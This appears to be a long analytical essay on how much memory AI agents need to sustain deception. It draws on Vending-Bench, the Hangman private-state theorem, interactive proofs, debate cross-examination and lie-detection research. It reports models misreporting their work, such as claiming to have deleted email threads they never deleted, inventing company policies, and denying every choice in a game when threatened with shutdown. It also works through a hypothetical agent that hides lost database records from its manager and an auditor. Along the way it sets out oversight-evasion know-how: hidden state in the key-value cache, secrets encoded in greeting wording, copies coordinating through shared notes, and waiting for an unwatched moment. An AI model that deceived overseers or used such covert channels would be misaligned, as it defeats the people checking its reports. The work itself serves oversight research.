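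*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is a test closer to real work, in which language models run a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, sets prices and tells a subagent to restock the machine. A run can last 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens, but the agent sees only the latest 30,000. It can also save notes in a scratchpad, a table of labelled entries and a searchable database, none with a set size limit.

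The score is the business's final net worth. The last two columns give the average day the context window filled up and the average day the agent stopped making sales.

| Model | Average net worth | Worst run | Window full (day) | Sales stop (day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 52 | 86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 33 | 35 |
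| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 57 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 32 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 47 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 111 | 25 |

One person also took the test, for five hours, and finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged much more, but sold nothing in its worst run.

Backlund and Petersson conclude that memory limits do not cause the failures, because the correlation between the last two columns is only 0.167 and most models stopped selling some time after the context window had filled. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical, as they would be if it had run only once.

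The order of events doesn't rule out forgetting either. An agent starts to lose old messages only when its window is full, so if forgetting caused the failures, they would come afterwards, as they did for seven of the nine models. But a high correlation between when the window fills and when the agent fails would not prove that forgetting was the cause, because an agent that uses few tokens per simulated day will reach both points later in the simulation.

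The records of individual runs are better evidence, and they mostly show misreadings. For example, a supplier's email gives an expected delivery date, and the agent tries to restock that morning, but the goods don't arrive until later in the day, so the subagent reports an error. A person would wait a few hours and try again, but the agents often treated the error as a disaster. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier increasingly extreme legal threats over goods that had already arrived.

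In most of these cases the agent could have looked up what it needed, either in its inbox or in the stock list. One run with Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered when the agent went back to a delivery email and noticed the date. In another, o3-mini began describing the action it wanted to take instead of using the required format, and kept doing so for about 1,300 messages. That looks a lot like self-conditioning, although the correct examples may also have dropped out of its context window by then.

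The agents also made poor use of their notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries in its scratchpad but never reread them. The human participant wrote down only things like suppliers' addresses and account numbers. Writing the summaries may still have helped Sonnet as a chain of thought does, but they didn't serve as memory.

These models are now old. Andon Labs, the company that made the test, later extended the simulation to a full year in Vending-Bench 2, and *AutoVend* (2026) lists several newer simulations of online shops and a supermarket. *AutoVend* also notes that it is hard to tell from a final result why an agent succeeded or failed, so higher profits alone would not show that newer models remember better.

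### The same model with more or less memory

The most direct test of whether memory is the problem is to change the memory and keep the model the same. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with larger windows did worse, and those with small windows did not use their notes noticeably more. With five runs per setting and large differences between runs, this is only weak evidence that more memory does harm, but the results give no sign that the model needed more.

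Sinha and colleagues found something similar when they gave Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns of the running-total task. The fewer turns it was given, the longer it kept going. The latest turn already contains the total, so dropping earlier turns removed some of the model's past mistakes without removing anything it needed. This would not work for a task that depended on a fact from the third turn.

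Working in short rounds with summaries also helped o3-mini on the competition problems that Madaan and colleagues gave it. Sung and colleagues' small knapsack model is the clearest case of an actual memory shortage, because its written working did not fit in the window. Clearing the window, without enlarging it, solved most of the problem. A full window also caused failures when Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the whole sum at every turn. The Gemma models made fewer mistakes at first, but the extra text filled the window sooner and their accuracy collapsed.

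*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model without written reasoning and put its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, far below the working week it reaches in METR's tests. But the two figures come from different tasks, and METR's agents also have tools, so the gap can't measure the value of written working memory alone.

### Advertised and effective context

A model's advertised context is the largest amount of text it accepts. Its effective context is the amount it can use about as accurately as a short text, which depends on the task. Finding one passage is much easier than noticing that two remarks half a million tokens apart contradict each other.

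By late 2026 the leading models were good at finding passages in long texts. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, but even rare misses can add up over a long task. If an agent needed 20 separate facts from such a text and found each with that probability, it would find all 20 only 47% of the time. It could improve on this by keeping important facts in a short file of notes, where it is less likely to miss them.

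Vending-Bench tested models with advertised limits of 100,000 to 2 million tokens but gave them at most 60,000 at a time. Their performance still deteriorated with a window of 10,000, so context length alone can't explain the failures.

### Whether memory is the bottleneck

Speed doesn't seem to limit present systems on these tasks. METR's agents usually work faster than people, and making a model faster wouldn't stop it from misreading its instructions. Speed would matter under a deadline, but neither METR's tasks nor the vending machine task requires the agent to finish before anyone else.

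The evidence that models are short of memory is far too weak to support the second premise. Models made mistakes even with everything they needed in their context window, left notes unread, and often did better when software removed old text. But most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and old text may distract a weak model more than a strong one. A current model might make good use of a context window that confused GPT-4o mini.

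Newer models usually gain skill, context and better memory tools at about the same time, so their progress doesn't settle the question. But the leading models' context windows hardly changed in the second half of 2026, while the tasks that frontier models could complete kept getting longer, so larger windows are unlikely to explain the latest gains. Those gains could still come from better compaction and note-taking, or from fewer mistakes per step.

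In a fair test, one current model would attempt the same week-long tasks with a context window of a million tokens, then half a million, then a quarter of a million, each time with and without notes. In a separate trial, the model would run at twice the speed. If the model's success rate fell sharply as the window shrank and notes did not restore it, memory would be the bottleneck. If notes restored most of the lost success, capping the window would have little effect unless the cap also covered the agent's files.

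## What a lasting deception has to remember

Suppose the agent that lost records while moving a company's database lost 300 of them, and has to deceive its manager and an auditor about the loss for weeks. How much memory this takes depends on what the agent can reread or work out again.

### Truth, story, audience and timing

The agent has to know the truth to steer people away from it. While the old database exists, the agent can find the missing records by comparing it with the new one. Once the company switches the old database off, the agent's memory may be the only record of the loss. If the agent then forgets the loss and rereads its own false report, it will keep telling people that every record arrived, but it will be mistaken instead of lying. The manager is still misled, though the agent may now expose the error by accident, for instance by recounting the customers and sending the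 manager the result.

The story is easier to keep, because everything the agent has said is in its sent messages, and it can reread them before each answer. It doesn't have to prepare the details either. When the auditor asks about the low count, the agent can make up an explanation on the spot, as long as it fits the earlier messages and whatever the auditor can check.

The agent may also have told different people different things. Perhaps an engineer believes that the 300 records are still waiting in a queue. The agent can look up what it told each person if it can open both conversations. But if one copy of the agent talks to the manager and another to the engineer, the copies need some way to share that information. Finally, the agent may have to act at the right moment, for example by restoring the records from a backup on a night when nobody is on duty.

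| What the agent needs | Where it can find it again | When it needs private memory |
|---|---|---|
| The truth: 300 records are missing | The old database, backups, logs | When no other trace of the loss remains |
| The story: every record arrived | Its own messages | Never, because a note of what it told people looks innocent |
| Who has heard which version | The separate conversations | When its copies can't see each other's conversations |
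| When to act | A clock, a staff rota, a visible event | When the moment is arbitrary and nothing marks it |

The agent therefore needs private memory only for things that it can't find in innocent places or work out again.

### The Hangman theorem

In Hangman, the host has to remember a secret word from one turn to the next. The host thinks of the word and shows a blank for each letter. The player guesses letters, and the host fills in the ones that are in the word.

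*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) calls this a private state interactive task. Before the first turn, the agent privately picks a secret *s* from a set of possible secrets. A fixed rule then uses the secret, the conversation so far and the latest message to determine the correct reply.

Many chat systems discard a model's reasoning after each answer, so the model sees only the public conversation when it replies. Baldelli and colleagues describe such an agent by the formula

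y ~ π(· | H, x)

Here *H* is the conversation so far, *x* is the player's new message, and the agent draws its reply *y* from probabilities that depend only on *H* and *x*. The agent's replies must all be correct for one fixed secret. They must also leave at least one other secret possible until the player's guesses identify the right one, so that the agent doesn't give its secret away. The theorem is that no agent of this type can guarantee both.

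For the proof, suppose the agent, as host, has shown six blanks and the player asks whether there is an A. If the agent picked GALAXY, it must fill in the second and fourth letters. If it picked JUNGLE, it must answer no. But the conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the agent has the same probability of answering yes in each and can't reliably answer correctly for both words.

Google's Gemini 3 made this mistake when Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with it in November 2025. According to the summary of its reasoning, Gemini chose GALAXY before the first guess. When the player asked about the letter A, the word in the summary was JUNGLE, and Gemini answered that there was no A. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played without having a secret word. All three models admitted this when the player asked whether the word was written down anywhere.

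### The forked-conversation test

To measure the problem, Baldelli and colleagues had a simple program play four turns against a model, then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, the program asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, it asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates included the revealed word, and all of them fitted the clues. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word, rejected the other four and hadn't leaked the secret earlier. The table shows how often it passed in 50 games per condition.

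| What the model could carry forward | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| The same, with the best of four existing memory systems | 6% | 14% | 6% | 8% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Private notes, rewritten after every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The notes were typically shorter than 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning. They held the word, the letters guessed and the lives left. The existing memory systems could have stored this too, but they saved what appeared in the conversation, such as the player's guess of H, and the word never appeared there.

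In the most successful version, software updated the notes after every turn. When the model had to decide whether to rewrite them, the scores fell to 50%, 72%, 12% and 78%. A model can therefore fail to record a secret even when it has a suitable place to store it.

A second task shows that memory isn't always enough. The model played a patient with a hidden illness while a program asked about symptoms, as a medical student might. With notes, GPT-OSS 120B's score rose from 26% to 96%, but Qwen3 32B's rose only from 12% to 18%, and it was 16% even with all its earlier reasoning available. Baldelli and colleagues found that Qwen3 32B tended to reveal the illness openly, and they suspect that training for helpfulness and transparency causes this.

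These notes were hidden only from the player. They were ordinary text that anyone running the system could have read. The experiment shows how little room a secret takes up, but it doesn't show that a model could hide one from its developer.

### A number that ChatGPT never chose

In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) looked at how quickly a host without a secret number contradicts itself in the game Bulls and Cows. The host is supposed to think of a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 has four digits in the right place, while 45987 has two that belong elsewhere.

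The game has 27,216 possible numbers, few enough for a program to check after every answer which ones still fit. On November 26, 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode, which told them each time that it had picked a number. By turns 4, 5, 5, 7 and 6 respectively, no number fitted all of its answers. In the fourth game, its first six answers left only 73685. When the player guessed that number, ChatGPT replied that just two digits were in the right place.

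When the player gave up and asked for the number, ChatGPT gave one in four of the five games, and each number contradicted at least four of its own earlier answers. In the fifth game, it said it had forgotten the number.

The study is very small, with five games on one account in one language, and OpenAI doesn't publish how the voice mode works. But the pattern matches simulations of hosts that have no secret. A simulated host that ignored its earlier answers had contradicted itself by turn 5 in 79% of games. One that took full account of them on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games.

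### Secrets that a model can work out again

The theorem has a gap. A host that always picks the word "planet" meets both of the theorem's requirements, although it sees only the public conversation and stores nothing between turns. Every reply is correct for that word, and other words fit the conversation until the guesses rule them out. The proof relies on two cases in which the same agent has picked different words, so it doesn't apply to a host that always picks the same one.

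The proof shows only that an agent that sees nothing but the conversation can't be correct for each of several secrets it might have picked, which is narrower than the theorem's wording. It covers secrets that an agent picks at random each time and doesn't write down. An agent that always picks the same secret is an exception, and real models are not far from it. Baldelli and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 120B revealed "planet" far more often than any other word, and that GPT-OSS 20B revealed "python" most often. They also note that a model with no randomness in its output would always pick the same secret after the same prompt. Their tests included some randomness, and the models didn't return to their most common word reliably enough to pass.

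A host can also vary its word without storing it. Suppose it has a list of 4,096 words and a fixed rule for turning the player's opening message into a number from 1 to 4,096. Different openings usually give different words, and a player who doesn't know the rule can't predict them. At each turn the host rereads the opening message and repeats the calculation. But a player who used the same opening twice would get the same word twice, and anyone with a copy of the model could find the word by running it on the same opening.

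A host could also play Bulls and Cows without keeping a secret number. Before each reply, it could list the numbers that fit its earlier replies, pick one at random, answer as if that were the secret, and then forget it. Such a host never contradicts itself. Kocakir and Ugurdag show that players can't distinguish it from an honest host by the results of the games, because the probabilities are the same whether the number is picked at random at the start or narrowed down at random with each reply. In their simulations, players needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host. A dishonest version, which always gave the reply that ruled out the fewest numbers, raised the average to 8.37.

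This host uses computing time instead of memory. The extra work is trivial for an ordinary program, which only has to check 27,216 numbers against a few earlier answers. A language model that tries to do this without a program is likely to make a mistake.

Most liars are in the same position as the improvising host. The manager can only check whether the agent's answers agree with one another and with the evidence, so the agent doesn't need to settle its story in advance. It would need to if the auditor could copy the conversation and question each copy separately, because the copies might improvise different explanations.

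The same reasoning applies to the motive for deceiving. If training has given a model a tendency to hide its mistakes, the tendency is in the weights, so the model will act on it whenever it reads about a mistake of its own, without needing a reminder in each session. But if the model forms a plan halfway through a project, after an unusual conversation or a chance event, it will lose that plan unless something in its context or files leads it to the same plan again.

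### What the key-value cache adds

Nobody can read the key-value cache directly, but it is a poorer hiding place than that suggests, because in a standard transformer the weights and the tokens up to a given point completely determine its entries at that point. Kocakir and Ugurdag point out that chance enters only when the software picks the next token, which then becomes part of the text.

The cache can therefore hold the results of earlier calculations. If the host has already derived "planet" from the opening message, the cache may hold that result and save the host from deriving it again. But the cache can't hold a random choice that had no effect on the tokens.

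These tokens include any that the user doesn't see, such as reasoning that a system keeps from turn to turn. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, newer Claude models keep their reasoning by default, and OpenAI lets developers keep it. A secret written in that reasoning would remain available in later turns, though the developer could read it.

There are two complications. First, if software removes old text but keeps cache entries that the model computed while it could still see that text, those entries may contain traces of it. Second, a model's visible wording is already partly random. A host might open one game with "Great!" and another with "Sure!", and a fixed rule could turn that choice into a secret word. An overseer would see the greeting but not know that it had a hidden meaning.

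### Waiting for the last round

Some deceptions consist of behaving well until a particular moment. Game theorists have used the prisoner's dilemma to work out how much memory this takes. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

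If the players repeat the game and know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Their choices in the round before can't change what happens in the last one, so they have no reason to cooperate there either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. With unlimited strategies, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing their own) consists of constant defection.

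*Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) restricts the players to finite automata. An automaton is much like the finite-state controller that steered the delivery robot, with the other player's moves as its observations. An automaton with 2^b states has *b* bits of memory.

An automaton that cooperates with a steady partner for 999,999 rounds and defects in the millionth needs a million states. With fewer, it would return to an earlier state before the final round and repeat the same moves, so it would never defect. Recording which state it is in takes about 20 bits, which fit easily into two tokens.

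Cooperation can survive when the number of states is limited. Neyman's survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states that for any whole number *k*, if the number of rounds *T* is large enough and each automaton has between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average score is within 1/*k* of the score for constant cooperation. The upper limit is far above *T*, so this holds even for players with plenty of states to count the rounds. The equilibrium strategies use those states for other tasks, such as reproducing a long random pattern of moves, and punish any mistake. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the result to two-player games in general, with an upper limit on the number of states for only one of the players. If both automata have a number of states that grows exponentially with *T*, which is roughly enough memory to record the whole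 game, the result is again constant defection.

This result only weakly supports the idea that limited memory makes agents safer. The theorem shows that players with limited memory can cooperate, not that they will, and an automaton that always defects needs only one state. A player also doesn't need the counter if its surroundings show the date. Neyman mentions a variation on the standard automaton in which moves may depend on the time, and an automaton of this kind could wait for the millionth round with a single state. An AI agent sees dates in emails, file names and logs, and it can use the length of its own transcript as a rough counter.

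Lasting deception needs very little memory, even if it needs memory more than speed, which was the argument's first premise. Storing a word from a list of 4,096 takes 12 bits, and a counter for a million rounds takes 20. If the agent had to remember which 300 of a million records were missing, a list of their numbers would take 6,000 bits, or fewer than a thousand tokens when written out. Any context window large enough for useful work could hold all of this many times over. Capping total memory would therefore do little to prevent such a deception, but letting overseers read everything the agent carried forward would make it much harder.

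### How agents deceived over many turns

Experiments on deception in longer interactions give some idea of whether real cases follow this pattern. In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models work through 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up company. A second model supervised, giving feedback and allowing up to three attempts per task. Events put the first model under pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless they had a report within two weeks. Afterwards, a third model read the whole history and marked each exchange as deceptive or honest.

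Across 11 models with 20 runs each, the share of deceptive exchanges ranged from 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.3% for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. The most common form was making things up. Xu and colleagues also describe "chains of deception", in which a model drifts from its instructions, nobody corrects it, and it eventually invents information. In one run, the supervisor told Gemini 2.5 Pro several times to include an identifying number when it cited a document. Gemini replied that it had absorbed the requirement, then cited documents incorrectly again.

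These figures measure how often the models deceived, not how long they could keep a deception going. Some of the cases, such as Gemini's citations, may be incompetence. The auditing model found nearly as many cases when it saw only the step right after each event. Access to the full history added 7.1%, and at most 12.6% of the added cases were omissions or false statements that came several turns after the event. The supervisor also kept only recent exchanges word for word and summarised the rest. A deceiver has to be consistent only where its audience can check, so it has less to remember when the supervisor keeps less detail.

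Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, tried to separate lying from incompetence by first checking that the model knew the truth. Each of 18 models played a customer service agent in 112 cases. Before each conversation, the model answered a neutral question, such as whether the customer was entitled to a refund. It then talked with the customer for up to ten turns, with a business reason to refuse but no instruction to lie. The researchers scored the model for lying only if the customer was owed something and the model had recognised this beforehand.

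Some models rarely made false claims under these conditions, while others did so in several of the eight lines of business. In five of the eight, the most common method was to invent a company policy. The agent didn't need private memory to keep track of the truth or the lie, because it could look up the customer's record and the real policy at any time, and any policy it had invented was in the conversation.

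*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with records of what they had done. Nine models carried out 477 everyday tasks with email, shopping and other applications, in runs that averaged 16 turns. Each task included some pressure to mislead, such as a faulty file or an order from someone in authority. Claude Opus 5 deceived the user in none of the runs that an auditing model could classify, GPT-6 Astra in 1.73% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.84%.

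Models did not consistently deceive more in longer runs. In one typical case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email searches, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. A model can tell a lie like this in one sentence at the end of the job, while the evidence is still in its context window. Zhang and colleagues also reran 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had misled the user after receiving an order at the start. When the order came at turn 2 instead, the model misled the user in 12 of 23 classified runs. Part of that drop is probably chance, because the researchers chose only tasks in which the model had deceived the user the first time.

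None of these three studies changed how much the agents could remember, so they can't show how a memory limit would affect deception. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it removed forgetting as an explanation. Models played Twenty Questions with a short list of objects and had to write down their chosen object at every turn, in a field that stayed in the conversation. After a few questions, the researchers copied the conversation and asked each copy about a different object, so one copy should have answered yes.

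With no threat, the three models never denied every object. When they were told that confirming their object meant losing, and that losing meant being shut down, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied every object in 26.72% of games and Qwen3 235B in 42%. GPT-4o still never did. The models that denied everything had their choice available to them, so the contradiction came from the threat. In Baldelli and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS 20B often denied every object because it had no stored secret to confirm. A questioner who sees only the denials can't tell whether a model is denying a choice it made or has no stored choice.

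## Questioning a deceiver that cannot recall its earlier answers

A lie takes up little memory, but a questioner can gain a great deal by removing the liar's memory of what else the questioner has asked. Computer scientists proved an exact version of this around 1990. Their result is harder to apply to an AI agent that is hiding a mistake, because a false story about the world need not contradict itself.

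### A weak verifier and a strong prover

An *interactive proof* is a conversation between two programs. The *prover* has unlimited computing power and tries to convince the *verifier* of a statement, which may be false. The verifier has only polynomial time, but it can flip coins that the prover can't predict. The system works if an honest prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true statement, while no prover has more than a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one.

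Suppose the prover claims that the formula h(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3y adds up to 12 over the four ways of setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1. The true total is 10. The verifier could easily add up four terms, but with 100 variables there would be 2^100. So it asks about one variable at a time:

1. The verifier asks for the total as a function of *x*, with *y* still summed over 0 and 1. The true answer is 4x + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. The prover needs 12, so it answers 4x + 4.
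2. The verifier picks a random value for *x*, say 5. The prover's answer gives 24, while the true value is 23.
3. The verifier asks for the formula as a function of *y* when *x* is 5. The true answer is 13y + 5, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 23. The prover needs 24, so it answers 12y + 6.
4. The verifier picks 7 for *y*. The prover's answer gives 90, but the verifier works out h(5, 7) itself and gets 96.

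Each lie has to be consistent with the previous one, so the prover has to lie about simpler and simpler questions until the verifier can check the answer alone. The prover avoids being caught only if a false line crosses the true one at the number the verifier picks, as would have happened here with *y* = 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks at random from a million numbers, a prover lying about a similar formula with 100 variables has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through all 100 rounds.

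Babai, Fortnow and Lund describe a version of this method in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had invented the method shortly before. Adi Shamir extended it to show that a single prover who remembers the whole conversation can convince the verifier of exactly the statements in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. The method can't go beyond PSPACE because a computer could try every possible conversation in turn, reusing the same memory each time, as the Hex program does with moves.

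### Answers fixed before the questions

A prover that hears all the questions before answering can adapt its lies to them. Suppose a decorator claims to have painted a kitchen, a hall and a study, each either red or blue, so that no two connected rooms have the same colour. The claim must be false, because each room has a door to both of the others and two colours can't make all three rooms different. But his customer has time to ask about only two rooms. Whichever two she picks, he says that one is red and the other is blue. She never catches him, because he chooses the colours after he hears her questions.

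If he had to write down all three colours beforehand, at least one pair would match, and she would pick that pair a third of the time.

She can get much the same effect by questioning his business partner separately. She asks the decorator about two rooms and the partner about one of those two, chosen at random. The partner doesn't know which other room she asked about, so his answers amount to a fixed list, which must give two rooms the same colour. When she asks the decorator about those two rooms, he has to name two different colours, so he contradicts his partner about at least one of them. There is an even chance that she asked the partner about that room. She therefore catches them in at least one round in six on average, and their chance of surviving 30 rounds is at most 0.4%.

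In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser compare isolated provers to two bank robbery suspects questioned in separate rooms. They prove that a verifier with several isolated provers can check exactly the same statements as a verifier with one prover whose answers are all fixed in advance. The provers don't have to forget everything, because the method works, according to Babai and colleagues, even if they talk to each other between rounds, as long as neither knows what the verifier is asking the other in the current round.

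A prover with fixed answers is like a book with one page for each possible question, which the verifier opens at a few random pages. If each question is 100 bits long, the book has about 10^30 pages. A prover that adapts its answers writes each page only after it sees where the verifier has opened the book.

A random check would normally miss a single false entry among 10^30. The verifier therefore requires the book to be written in a redundant code based on polynomials, in which any two valid books differ in almost every entry. Babai and colleagues used this method to prove that a verifier can check every statement in NEXP if the prover's answers are fixed. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time. Fortnow and colleagues note that most theorists believe NEXP is larger than PSPACE. If so, a verifier can check more when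 the prover can't adapt each answer to the other questions.

### Why a consistent story can survive

The theorem requires the provers to be completely isolated from each other. Babai and colleagues rule out even signals sent through the timing of messages. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* shows that two provers that share entangled quantum particles can defeat the check of one prover's answers against the other's without exchanging messages. Copies of an AI agent have much simpler ways to communicate, such as a shared folder or a log that both can read.

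The provers may, however, agree on a complete plan before the questioning starts. This doesn't help them, because the statement is mathematical and the verifier can see the whole problem. Any complete set of answers supporting a false statement must contain a flaw, and the verifier's questions are designed to find it.

Most lies don't contradict themselves. Suppose an agent loses 300 database records, tells people that 300 customers closed their accounts in March, and leaves a note saying so where its copies can read it. An auditor could question two copies separately about the number of customers, the month and the reason for the low record count, and get the same answers every time, even though the story is false.

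The auditor would do better to ask questions whose answers can be checked against other evidence. If closing an account always produces a final invoice, for instance, the auditor can ask for the 300 invoices. It is less reliable to compare two copies' answers about something the note doesn't cover, such as the date the last account closed. If each copy picked one of the 31 days of March at random, they would agree only one time in 31, but copies of the same model tend to improvise in the same way, much as GPT-OSS 120B kept returning to "planet" in Hangman. Honest copies might also disagree if neither knows the date and both guess.

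### Cross-examination in AI debate

*Debate* is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for different answers, and a less capable judge decides which one wins. In an idealised version, where the judge has polynomial time and both debaters play perfectly, the honest side can win on any question in PSPACE.

In late 2019 Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested debate with people, using short but confusing physics problems. They wanted judges to identify the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The dishonest debater often got away with using an ambiguous term and deciding later what it meant.

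For example, a debater might claim that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To support this, it claims that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. It lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent challenges the first count, and 5 and 7 if the opponent challenges the second.

The team's remedy was *cross-examination*, in which the honest debater may question a copy of its opponent as it was before the challenge. This copy has no information about which claim is under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it counts 5 in only one range, the claim about the other range is false. If it counts 5 in both, the two totals can't simply be added. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. In theory, this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, for the same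 reason as with isolated provers. Baldelli and colleagues also questioned separate copies when they branched their Hangman conversations.

With human debaters, the team could only imitate copying. One of its ideas was to use teams of two and have one member leave the room before the debate began. AI systems are easy to copy, but the questioner still has to choose questions carefully. Two copies that answer "yes" to everything never contradict each other if they are asked the same question, so the questioner might ask one whether 5 is in the range and the other whether 5 is outside it.

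Cross-examination also works only if the honest debater knows what to ask. In one debate about water squirting from pipes, the honest side was fairly sure an argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Removing the opponent's memory helps little if the flaw is in an argument too long for either side to understand.

### Whether lying strains human memory

Psychologists have suggested that lying takes extra mental effort, because a human suspect who lies has to suppress the truth, watch how the listener reacts and remember the false version without being able to reread the interview. An interviewer might therefore expose liars by making the interview harder.

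People take longer to lie than to tell the truth. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) combined 21 experiments in which 792 participants gave true and false answers on a computer. In some trials, the participants also had an extra burden, such as remembering a string of letters or answering in a foreign language.

| Condition | Average time for a true answer | Average time for a lie | Difference |
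|---|---|---|---|
| No extra burden | 1,019 ms | 1,205 ms | 186 ms |
| Extra burden | 1,054 ms | 1,201 ms | 147 ms |

The extra burden slowed true answers but hardly affected lies, which made the two harder to tell apart. Only two of the 21 experiments found the expected effect, while eight found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

*Reaction Time as an Actual and a Perceived Cue to Deception* (Brennan and Hutchison, 2025) tested memory more directly. Participants memorised a pattern of dots, answered eight questions about themselves, some truthfully and some with lies, and then reproduced the pattern. In the larger of two experiments, with 155 people, lies took 455 milliseconds longer than true answers when the pattern was easy and 436 milliseconds longer when it was hard. The smaller experiment had found that a hard pattern slowed lies more, but the larger one did not replicate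 this. Brennan and Hutchison suspect that some participants stopped thinking about the dots while they answered. Their 2026 follow-up, *The Role of Attentional Control in Deception While Under Cognitive Load*, again found no link between the added load and how often observers detected the lies.

Evidence on whether people with better working memory are better liars is also mixed. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* describes one study in which people who did well on a memory test seemed more credible, and others that found no such relationship.

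Interviewers can also make lying harder without giving people a second task. The *cognitive approach* to lie detection includes imposing a mental burden, encouraging people to say more and asking unexpected questions. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) combined studies of this approach, 14 of which compared it directly with standard interviews. Overall accuracy was 71% with the cognitive approach and 56% with standard interviews. Correct identification rose from 47% to 67% for lies and from 57% to 67% for true statements. The overall 71% is higher than both 67% figures, so the three averages can't come from the same studies with the same weights.

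In *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018) re-analysed the data and found a much smaller advantage for the approach. They objected that Vrij and colleagues had mixed human observers' judgements with classifications by statistical methods, that accuracy in the standard interviews was unusually low, and that the strongest support came from the least reliable data. In their reply, *A re-analysis that supports our main results*, Vrij and colleagues rejected these criticisms, but said both teams had concluded that the approach brought a "modest improvement".

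Later, Mac Giolla and Luke (2020), in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy*, looked only at human observers, for whom guessing would give about 50%:

| Observers judging interviews that used the cognitive approach | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All observers | 60% |
| All observers, after a correction for bias | 55% |
| Observers who did not know what to look for | 52% |
| Observers who knew what to look for | 76% |

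The figure for informed observers is promising, but Mac Giolla and Luke found signs of publication bias towards favourable results and little research on liars who use countermeasures. In *A Metascientific Empirical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection*, Neequaye (2022) reviewed 24 publications and concluded that their justifications for the underlying theory were too unsystematic for anyone to design a severe test of it.

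Honest people also change their accounts when they are questioned repeatedly. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes an experiment in which people recalled the same event twice, with different prompts. Details that appeared in both accounts were 95% accurate, those added the second time were 87% accurate, and those left out the second time were 93% accurate. Details that contradicted each other were only 49% accurate. An interviewer who treats every change as a sign of lying will therefore suspect many honest witnesses. A direct contradiction is better evidence than an added or omitted detail that something is wrong.

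### Follow-up questions to language models

Unlike a person, a language model can reread the whole conversation before it replies. To stop it from consulting its earlier answers, an interviewer has to delete part of the conversation or question an earlier copy. Doing this to an honest model also removes its memory, so it may guess and contradict itself.

Most recent tests have not restricted the model's memory and have looked for other signs in its answers. *Did you lie?* (2026) followed a model's statement by asking whether it had lied in its last message, allowing only "yes" or "no". The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect lies as the model answered, without relying on which answer it gave. The probe's median balanced accuracy across the models was 82%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share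 of honest statements cleared, so guessing gives 50%. Two other wordings, which asked whether the model had been honest or truthful, gave 79%.

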